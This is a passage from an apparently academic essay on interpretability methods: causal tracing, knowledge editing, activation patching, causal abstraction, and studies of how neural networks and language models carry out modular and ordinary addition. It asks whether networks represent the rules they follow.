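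Success was so close to the maximum that little variation was left for tracing to explain, but this can't be the only reason tracing added so little. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

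They concluded that tracing finds where information passes on its way to the answer, while editing finds where a change can override that information. A successful edit at one place therefore doesn't show that the network computed the answer there.

Later research supports the warning, with some qualifications. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, reports that rewording a prompt can move the traced location. Tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one of these models but only 0.33 in another. These figures compare layers, so even the high one doesn't show that tracing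 can pick the best layer for editing a particular fact.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports a similar problem with editing activations. In a model with 7 billion weights, Wang and Veitch used probes to select the 16 of 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same at 16 random heads had much less effect. This looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

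The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random heads then often did as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as retraining the attention output weights throughout the model. When Wang and Veitch tested 24 single heads chosen at random, five were enough, and none of the five had scored well with the probes. They concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence of location.

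Trained edits seem to be open to the objection that the training can supply the behaviour the edit is supposed to uncover. This is less of a problem with patching, because the researcher copies a state that the network itself produced. An edit is also better evidence if the same amount of effort fails elsewhere, but few studies had made that comparison.

### Editing a general rule

Most of this research concerns single facts. Researchers who use logical rules often do so only to check whether a fact edit has spread to its consequences, as in several of the benchmarks reviewed in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026). For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. The researchers don't try to change the rule connecting cities to countries.

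In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited the rules themselves. They collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and wrote a false version of each as a formula, a description and a numerical example. For the geometric mean of *a* and *b*, the false formula is √(*a* + *b*) instead of √(*a* × *b*), the false description is "the square root of the sum of the numbers", and the false example gives 5 instead of 12 for 16 and 9.

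In all four models that they traced, the effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in earlier layers than those for numerical examples. In GPT-J, the peaks were at layers 2–4 and 13–15. Their editing method therefore makes one change in the early layers for the formula and description, and another in the middle layers for the example. They compared it with MEMIT, a version of ROME that spreads its change over several layers. The results for Qwen2-7B show what made the difference:

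| Edit | New answer to the edited prompt | Correct use of the new rule on numbers | Consistency across the three forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form edited independently | 97.8% | 39.9% | 19.6% |
| All three forms, in the same layers | 97.2% | 50.6% | 82.5% |
| All three forms, in the layers found by tracing | 98.2% | 64.6% | 87.6% |

Most of the gain in consistency seems to come from inserting all three forms. The choice of layers, which Wang and colleagues emphasise, adds only about five points to consistency, but it adds 14 when the rule is applied to numbers.

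The first row is the most interesting for the question of representation. If a model used one component both to state the formula and to calculate with it, editing that component should change both. MEMIT almost always changed the answer to the prompt it edited, but the new rule seldom carried over to the other forms. Either these models have no such component or the edits missed it. An edit that inserts all three forms doesn't settle whether the component exists, because it is closer to teaching the model three related facts. It would be better evidence if the model gave 7 as the "geometric mean" of 25 and 24 after an edit to the formula alone.

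### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Patching a whole component is often too crude for networks with distributed representations, because the component carries many contents at once. Researchers therefore patch a single *direction* in the space of activations and leave the rest unchanged. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and p is how far an activation extends along it, then

patched activation = original activation + (p_source − p_original) **v**.

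Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can work by opening a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrated this with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

- The first unit equals *x*, but the output ignores it.
- The second unit is always 0, and the output would count it twice if it were ever active.
- The third unit equals *x*, and the output adds it once.

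Only the third unit affects the output. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in states from a run where the input was 5.

| What the patch copies | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The first and second units | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the sum of the first two units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

The patch in the third row takes the sum of the first two units, 5, from the other run and keeps their original difference, 1, which sets the units to 3 and 2. This activates the dormant second unit, and the output becomes 5, as if the patch had copied the real signal. The direction works because it combines the first unit, which varies with the input but does not affect the output, with the second, which can affect the output but never varies with the input.

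Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the answer is "Mary". They used training to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research indicated that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference, by 8%.

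They also found that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. Such an edit could therefore succeed through a dormant pathway whether or not the edited weights had stored the fact. This would explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search for directions, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the tiny network's output can also be correctly described as (first + second) − (first − second) + third, or *x* − *x* + *x*. On this description, the patch changes a real copy of the input that another copy normally cancels.

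Wu and colleagues also criticised the test for illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero, and counts the direction as illusory if patching the remainder has much less effect. For the third unit, which everyone agrees is genuine, patching the remainder raises the output to only 1.8 instead of 5. This is weaker evidence against the test than it looks, because the remainder is shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues say in a note that correcting the length would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network the correction brings the output back to 5. The corrected test then also counts the misleading direction as genuine. This network is too small to show whether the test works, because it has a single output, whose weights respond to only one direction.

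Their doubts about the evidence from GPT-2 are more persuasive. The model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, but the patches in its MLP layers changed its answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find any relevant structure.

Whether the effect deserves to be called an illusion matters less for Cummins's criterion. F has to account for the capacity that the network actually has, so a pathway that is silent on every ordinary input can't be F, however real it is. Comparing a direction with its whole component is a useful warning sign, since in the tiny network it exposes the misleading patch at once. It isn't conclusive, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues did validate in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than patching the whole state around it, according to *Whose Effect Is It?*

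### Networks with a known program

These methods are easy to judge on the tiny network because we can see how it works. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, provides larger networks of this kind. It turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training.

One such program calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network first marks each position with 1 if its token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention step then averages the marks up to each position. For the text "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Changing the second mark to 1 should give 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. If changing what a method identifies as the second mark produces any other result, the method is wrong.

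A compiler gives each variable its own place, so compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Failing on them counts strongly against a method, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a trained network. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released by Aaron Mueller and colleagues in 2025, mostly uses trained language models. One part compares methods for finding the components that matter for a task, and the other compares methods for finding particular variables, such as whether to carry in two-digit addition. The best method for finding variables was a trained search for directions, the kind of method Makelov and colleagues had criticised. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into interpretable parts without anyone specifying the variables in advance, did no better than individual units. The true mechanism is unknown for most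 of these models, so MIB scores a method by the effects of its interventions rather than by whether it recovers a known program.

A compiled network represents its program weakly, even when we know the program. The weights make the network go through the program's steps, and the program's text explains why the network has those weights, but the text isn't in the network. Tracr read the text, much as an interpreter would, but finished before the network processed any input. The weights correspond to the program part by part, so an engineer could recover the text from them, as an engineer could from the wiring of Cummins's chess player. In both cases the structure may represent the program to the engineer, but the machine has no process that reads it.

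A compiled network can therefore respond to every intervention exactly as its program predicts without strongly representing anything in the program. A more revealing test is to find out what a researcher has to change in order to change the rule. In the compiled network, the rule changes only if the weights do. A language model that takes its rule from the prompt may be different. A researcher could define "#" as addition in one prompt and as subtraction in another, ask for 8 # 3 in both, and copy a state from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from 11 to 5, and the state has the same effect with other numbers, then the state helps determine which instruction the model executes, as the stored text of (R) does in FIXIT. Researchers have found states of roughly this kind, called function vectors. The state could still be a label for a procedure in the weights.

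### Harding's three requirements

A state must do more than affect behaviour to represent something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three requirements from the philosophy of cognitive science and gives a test for each. Harding regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

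| Requirement | Test | For a suspected carry state |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | A probe can predict the property from them | A probe can tell which sums carry |
| Use: the system uses this information for its task | Removing the information makes the output worse | Without it, the tens digit is often wrong |
| Misrepresentation: the state could be wrong about an input | Correcting a wrong state makes the output better | The network gets 38 + 24 wrong, and switching the state to "carry" fixes the answer |

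The interventions in the last two rows must leave all other information in the activations unchanged. Harding illustrates this with a sentence that lacks its verb, "The man with the children … at us". A model prefers "waves" to "wave", supposedly because it represents "man" as singular. If a researcher removes the information about number and the preference disappears, that supports the explanation only if the intervention didn't also scramble the model's information about which noun goes with the verb. Harding proposes checking that probes for other properties give the same results as before. Nobody can check every property, so this control is always approximate.

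The third requirement is the most disputed. *Use and usability* (2026) supports it with the example of someone wearing prism glasses, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. This person's internal states depend on what is in view as reliably as anyone else's, so they carry just as much information, and information alone gives no reason to call any of them mistaken. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement. Harding had argued that representation explains a system's successes and misrepresentation explains its failures, and the paper replies that neither explains anything alone. A network with a correct carry state can still get the sum wrong if a later layer mishandles it. That is true, but it doesn't undermine Harding's test, because the researcher corrects the state and leaves the later layers unchanged.

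Harding's requirements apply to properties of an input, such as whether a sum requires carrying. A researcher can apply them to a rule by treating the rule in force as the property. Suppose the prompt defines "#" as subtraction, but the model answers 11 to 8 # 3. If a probe reads "addition" from some state, and changing that state to the one for subtraction changes the answer to 5, then the model had misrepresented its instruction. A compiled network cannot make this kind of error, because it has no state that represents which program it is running.

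## Third test: match the network to a whole procedure

Patching one state can show that an adding network uses something like a carry, but a rule for adding has several steps that have to fit together. To test them all at once, a researcher writes down the whole procedure, pairs each of its variables with some part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the part paired with it. If the effects always match, the procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but gets the causes and effects right.

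### Swapping part of a sum

Suppose a network adds three digits, and a researcher thinks that it adds the first two and then the third. This procedure has one intermediate variable, S:

S = a + b, then answer = S + c.

The researcher also needs an *alignment*. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines this as a set of units for each variable, together with a function that translates the units' activations into values of the variable. We know the translations for the inputs and the output from the way people use the network. The translation for S is a guess that experiments have to test.

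The experiments use *interchange interventions*, in which the researcher makes the same activation patch in the network and in the procedure. For example, the base input might be 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input 7 + 1 + 5. In the procedure, S is 8 for the source, and replacing the base's value of 5 with 8 gives 8 + 4 = 12. The researcher then copies the activations of the units paired with S from the source run into the base run. If the network also outputs 12, the network and the procedure agree on this pair of inputs. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of pairs on which they agree.

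Here are the results for two imaginary networks that always add correctly when we don't intervene on them. The chosen units hold a + b in one network, but only a in the other, where later layers add b and c.

| Base | Source | Procedure after the swap | Network whose units hold a + b | Network whose units hold only a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 + 4 | 7 + 1 + 5 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 + 6 + 2 | 3 + 3 + 8 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
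| 5 + 2 + 1 | 4 + 2 + 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 + 4 + 6 | 2 + 8 + 1 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Interchange accuracy | | | 100% | 25% |

The network whose units hold only a gets the third row right by luck, because the middle digit is 2 in both inputs. Random digits would match one time in ten, so over many pairs its score would fall to about 10%. Even that low score would be evidence only against this choice of units, since the network might hold a + b somewhere else.

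The choice of inputs matters as much here as it does for probes. With 1 + 2 + 3 as the base and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source, a procedure that starts with a + b and one that starts with b + c both predict 12, so this pair of inputs can't distinguish them.

In a network with distributed representations, there may be no set of whole units that holds S. Researchers then rotate the activation space, which describes the same states along new axes, and pair S with some of those axes. The trained search for directions that did well on MIB works this way.

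### From causes to representations

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a general account of computation on this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Their principle, "No computation without abstraction", means that a system implements a procedure only if the procedure is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after we redescribe the system's states in new variables.

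Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are related in the same way, with both matching or both differing. One procedure is to compare the shapes, compare the faces, and then compare the two results. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues describe, two hidden units compare the faces. One subtracts the second face's input from the first's, the other does the reverse, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Their outputs are therefore equal only when the faces match, and together the two units correspond to the variable "the faces match".

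On this account, the two units represent a match between the faces because of their place in the procedure. They also meet Harding's requirements of information, use and possible misrepresentation. This is a good candidate for the definition of representation that Cummins's criterion lacks.

But the account assigns content only to variables. In the three-digit sum, S has a vehicle, while the instruction "add c to S" is the link from S to the answer. The network's weights implement that link, and the alignment assigns them no content. A perfect match therefore shows that the network executes the instruction, which is weak representation. To test for strong representation, the researcher would have to add a variable whose value is the rule itself, such as a variable for whether "#" currently means addition or subtraction.

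### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known match between a trained network and a whole procedure. The network adds whole numbers modulo 113, which means the count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network was a transformer with a single layer, four attention heads and 512 ordinary units. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these right but failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

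The network had learnt to place numbers on a circle and add their angles. The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7, where neighbouring numbers are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. To add 3 and 6:

1. Turn each number into a point on the circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. The point for 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43). The point for 6 is at 308.6 degrees, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78).
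2. Combine the points with the standard formulas for the sum of two angles, A and B:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.56 + 0.34 = −0.22
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.27 + 0.70 = 0.97
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(2π(a + b − c)/7), which is highest when c is at the same place on the circle as the combined point.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
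|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The winner is 2, which is correct because 3 + 6 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

With a modulus of 113 the points are much closer together, and on a single circle the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once. Each circle can be divided into 113 equal steps. Consecutive numbers are 14 steps apart on one circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart on the others. On the 14-step circle, a number 8 away from the right answer lands almost on top of it, because 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full circle. That number scores 0.998 there but −0.99 on the 35-step circle. When the network adds up the scores from all five circles, the right answer is well ahead.

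### The evidence for the method

The network's vectors for the numbers vary strongly at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of these, one for each circle. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, approximate the weights from the 512 units to the output with an error of less than 0.55% of the weights' size. Along these directions, the cosine and sine of the combined angle explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the units' activations. A formula with five fitted numbers, one per circle, explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. There are 1,442,897 of these scores, one for every combination of two inputs and a possible answer, so a formula with so few fitted numbers is very unlikely to fit them this well by chance.

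Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, replacing the activations of 433 units with simple formulas that each used the sines and cosines of one frequency. This raised the network's error, measured by the probability it gives to the right answers, by only 3% and didn't change its accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the error considerably, while keeping only the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the units' activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

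These interventions follow the same logic as the three-digit example, although Nanda and colleagues didn't report an interchange accuracy. The interventions are strong evidence that the network executes the method on all its inputs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicates the result for 113 and extends the approach to other mathematical operations.

The training history also shows how the procedure replaced the memorised answers. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and didn't use the five frequencies. The circular mechanism then grew until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new sums remained poor. By about pass 14,000 the memorised answers had mostly gone, because the training favoured small weights and the circular method needed less weight than memorising. For thousands of passes, then, the network contained both something like a lookup table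 and a procedure for the same sums. A researcher who tested only its answers would have missed the procedure until late in training.

### What the network represents

The activations represent numbers. One point on the circle stands for 3, another stands for 6, and the combined point stands for their sum. Interventions confirm that the network uses these points to get its answers. The weights carry out the steps that turn some points into others. Nanda and colleagues found no state with the content "add the numbers and start again at 0 after 112", and their explanation works without one. The network therefore represents its rule weakly, like Cummins's hardwired chess player.

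The network conforms perfectly to the obvious rule for adding modulo 113, but it executes a different one. The obvious rule is to add the numbers normally and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. For 100 + 50, this gives 150, then 37. On each of the network's circles, 150 and 37 are the same point, so the network never has a separate state for 150.

The modulus, 113, is implicit in the spacing of all the points and in the weights that compute the scores. An engineer who wanted to change it to 97 would have no stored 113 to edit, just as Hofstadter's programmer had no stored number of users to edit.

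The case for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is much better. The same mechanism handles all 12,769 sums, so it is a common cause of the kind Davies required. *Assign and Add* (2026) extends this to a small transformer that does modular addition on numbers given either directly or as the values of variables defined earlier in the prompt. For the same sum, the activations just before the final layer's ordinary units were very similar in the two formats, and much less similar when the researchers shuffled the pairs. This suggests that a single mechanism handles both formats, though an intervention that disrupted both would be stronger evidence than similar activations.

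### The clock and the pizza

Other networks trained on modular addition use a different procedure. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. The ordinary kind used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*. In the other kind, the attention step gave fixed weights to the two numbers, whatever they were. These networks also placed numbers on circles, but then used a different method, called the *pizza*.

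The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The clock procedure has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. One unit outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when −x is positive, and their sum is the absolute value of x.

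The weakness of the pizza is that a halfway point close to the centre is close to every line. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are directly opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their halfway point exactly at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. For a modulus of 7, the two methods give these scores:

- Clock: cos(2π(a + b − c)/7)
- Pizza: |cos(π(a − b)/7)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/7)

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Four sums whose answer is 2 show its effect.

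| Sum | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Pizza networks make up for this by combining circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

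The extra factor also shows which procedure a network uses. In the pizza network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, but it hardly did in the clock network. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores on each circle.

The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the same scores. A researcher who had not thought of the pizza formula might have accepted that as a decent fit and attributed the rest to noise. High figures, such as the 95% for the network that adds modulo 113, are more convincing when a rival formula fits the same data clearly worse.

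Whether the clock and the pizza are two procedures depends on the level of description, as Hahn and Chater said of claims about rules in general. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for networks that learn this task. Both the clock and the pizza place the numbers on circles, combine them and score the possible answers, so they execute the same instructions at that level. They differ at the more detailed level of multiplying or averaging.

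### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and researchers have described the result in at least three ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models use a version of the clock. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which GPT-J got right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models represent a number by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line. A circle combined with a line gives a spiral, or *helix*. The circle of 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle of 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even.

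To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in a state rebuilt from the helix alone. At the best layer, this raised the score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the whole original state and 3.09 for a state rebuilt from a curve with the same number of terms but no circles. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last position. The ordinary units in layers 14 to 18 then construct the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

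Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the crucial step, how the units combine two helices into one, and they note that Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated it in the small network either. They also found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods. The evidence for how the models represent numbers is therefore stronger than the evidence for the procedure they use to add them.

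Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had come to a very different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argued that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models have no single algorithm for arithmetic, only a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a unit that responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one unit in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, so it raises the score of 158 for 226 − 68. No unit produces the answer alone, but many units together raise the right answer's score.

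About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to at least one heuristic. When they switched off all the units for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on the problems it covered, and by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant units than problems it got right, but those units gave the right answer slightly less support in total, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of heuristics.

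These accounts are less opposed than they sound, because both can describe the same unit. Nikankin and colleagues treat a unit that responds to every sum ending in 8 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as reading a position on the circle of 10. They disagree about whether the units work together as steps of one procedure. If the units do, swapping in the helix for a different sum should reliably change the model's answer to match that sum, whichever heuristics apply. The patches in GPT-J suggest that this happens. But heuristics better explain why the models' errors are so uneven, since a procedure that works for 98% of sums should also work for the rest unless something interferes with it.

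*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds using two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, if the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the exact path finds that it ends in 5, the sum must be 95. This method has no step that corresponds to carrying a one from the ones column to the tens, so a model that adds this way conforms to the schoolbook rule without executing it.

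Two papers from 2026 help reconcile these findings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that single units in Llama 3.1 8B track the last digit or the tens digit of a sum, much like the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other units track the sum's remainder after division by some number, such as whether it is odd or even, as a unit reading one of the circles would.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses this same base-10 addition mechanism for questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. It doesn't have a separate mechanism for each, with the count restarting after 12 for months. Presumably it adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts this to February. If so, it has the unwrapped total, which the network for addition modulo 113 never has.

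This is some of the best evidence that a language model has tacit knowledge of a general rule. By Evans's test, damage to the shared mechanism should impair sums, months and weekdays together. But a shared circuit need not contain a statement of the rule, so Stabler's reply to Pylyshyn still applies.

### Many explanations for one network

More than one procedure can match a network perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could check nearly every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One procedure for computing XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks for A without B and for B without A, and outputs 1 if it finds either.

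Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. First, they searched for parts of the network that still computed XOR with the rest removed, and found 85. They then tried to label the units in each part as logic gates, and found 45,543 consistent labellings, about 536 per part. Second, they paired the variables of two candidate procedures with groups of units in every possible way. They found 159 pairings with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each procedure.

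One unit can have several labels. Suppose its activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. The unit computes "A or B" if we count activations above 0.5 as "yes", and "A and B" if we count only those above 1.5.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect pairings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect pairing. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

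These totals overstate the difficulty of finding out which rule a network executes. They count the same procedure in two places as two explanations, and they include parts of the network that may differ only by a connection that does nothing. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which do little to narrow down the procedure, though Méloux and colleagues did add some noise to them. Still, two different procedures both passed the interchange test perfectly. Kripke's modest point, that a finite set of answers fits many rules, therefore has a parallel inside the network, where a finite set of interventions can fit several procedures.

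Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. A researcher who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. A researcher who does need one could require it to account for all of the network's states, including those it would otherwise leave out, or to pass several different kinds of test. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't help much in their experiments, because no single explanation was clearly the simplest.

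### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If there is no limit on how complicated the map between a network and a procedure can be, then any network that performs a task matches any procedure for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
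- At every layer, some state would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to have room for the procedure's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks, although they accept that the second and third can fail. The result holds because, if a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input. The map can then compute what the procedure would answer after an interchange and select a state that makes the network give that answer, so the map carries out the procedure and the network only passes on the answer.

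Their experiments show that this is also a practical problem. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, like the one about Mary, John and the milk, and a procedure that keeps track of the order of the names. With a complicated enough map, the interchange accuracy was close to 100% even for language models with random weights. It was also high for two small trained models that can't do the task. Simple rotations came close to a perfect match only for a model that had learnt the task.

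Powerful maps raise the same problem as powerful probes, except that a powerful map can execute a whole procedure that the network never executed. An obvious remedy is to limit the map to rotations and other linear changes, as most researchers already do. This assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, but Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that some networks store some variables in other ways, which a linear map would miss. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. They recommend a linear map when there are independent reasons to expect linear storage, and otherwise see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

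Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues emphasise this remedy most, because a good explanation should predict what a system will do in untested situations. If a child judges shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. A map that can only steer the network through familiar cases can't support such a prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence from language models that variables found with linear maps help predict whether a model will succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task.

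Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to say that a network implements every procedure that some map can match to it, and to treat generalisation as a further requirement on explanations. They illustrate the drawback of this view with another circuit for the task with shapes and faces. The circuit has one state for whether the shapes match and another for the final answer, which it computes from all four inputs in a single step. It has no state for whether the faces match, but an observer can work this out because the faces match exactly when the two states are equal. Under an unrestricted map, the circuit therefore implements the procedure that compares the faces.

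Cummins's criterion needs a stricter standard because the state for the shapes doesn't affect this circuit's answer. A description that includes this state as a step toward the answer shows how an observer could control the circuit, but not how the circuit works.

The network that adds modulo 113 does well on this test. Nanda and colleagues described its states with a few sines and cosines, which they read off along straight directions. This map has so few adjustable parts that it could hardly have done the addition itself. They checked the result on every possible input, including the 70% of pairs left out of training.

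## Fourth test: find out whether the system can use the rule in reasoning

The network that adds modulo 113 can do nothing with its rule except add. A person who knows the rule can also state it, work out what follows from it, change it if it doesn't suit its purpose, and apply it to a clock with a different number of hours. Cummins required a belief to be available as a premise and open to evidence, and these four abilities are ways to test for that. The tests are easy to run on language models because a researcher can simply ask the model questions. But a model can answer correctly without using the rule that governs its behaviour.

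### One rule in two places

Suppose one model's prompt contains the rule "answer in French if the question mentions a city". A second model has no such rule in its prompt, but its developers have *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) on thousands of questions, where only those mentioning a city had French answers. The two models may behave identically on ordinary questions. But if the second has learnt only a connection between cities and French, they should differ on other tests.

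| Test | Rule in the prompt | Rule in the weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording: "What should I see in the Eternal City?" | French, if the model knows that this means Rome | French only if the trained connection extends beyond ordinary city names |
| Reversal: "You followed your rule and answered in English. Did the question mention a city?" | No, by inference from the rule | A guess |
| Explanation: "Why did you answer in French?" | The model can quote the rule | No explanation, or a plausible invention |
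| Revision: "The rule is meant to help tourists, and 190 of the last 200 who asked about cities were German." | The model can propose changing French to German | The model has no rule to revise, and goes on answering in French |

The reversed inference has to be that if an answer is in English, the question wasn't about a city. The rule doesn't imply that every French answer follows a question about a city, since someone might have asked for French.

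*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) provides some evidence for the general pattern. Overall, models given information in the prompt generalised more flexibly than models fine-tuned on the same information. However, fine-tuned models could sometimes handle reversals when the information belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. Fine-tuning also worked better when the training data included inferences that a model had drawn from the information in a prompt. The right-hand column therefore describes what to expect from a bare connection, but a fine-tuned model may have more than that.

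### Does the written rule meet the criterion?

The line in the prompt explains why the system executes this instruction and not another, even though it can't produce French without the weights that process it and generate the words. If someone changes "French" to "German" in the prompt, the same weights will produce German. FIXIT's stored rule likewise explained which instruction the system executed, even though it needed a look-up routine.

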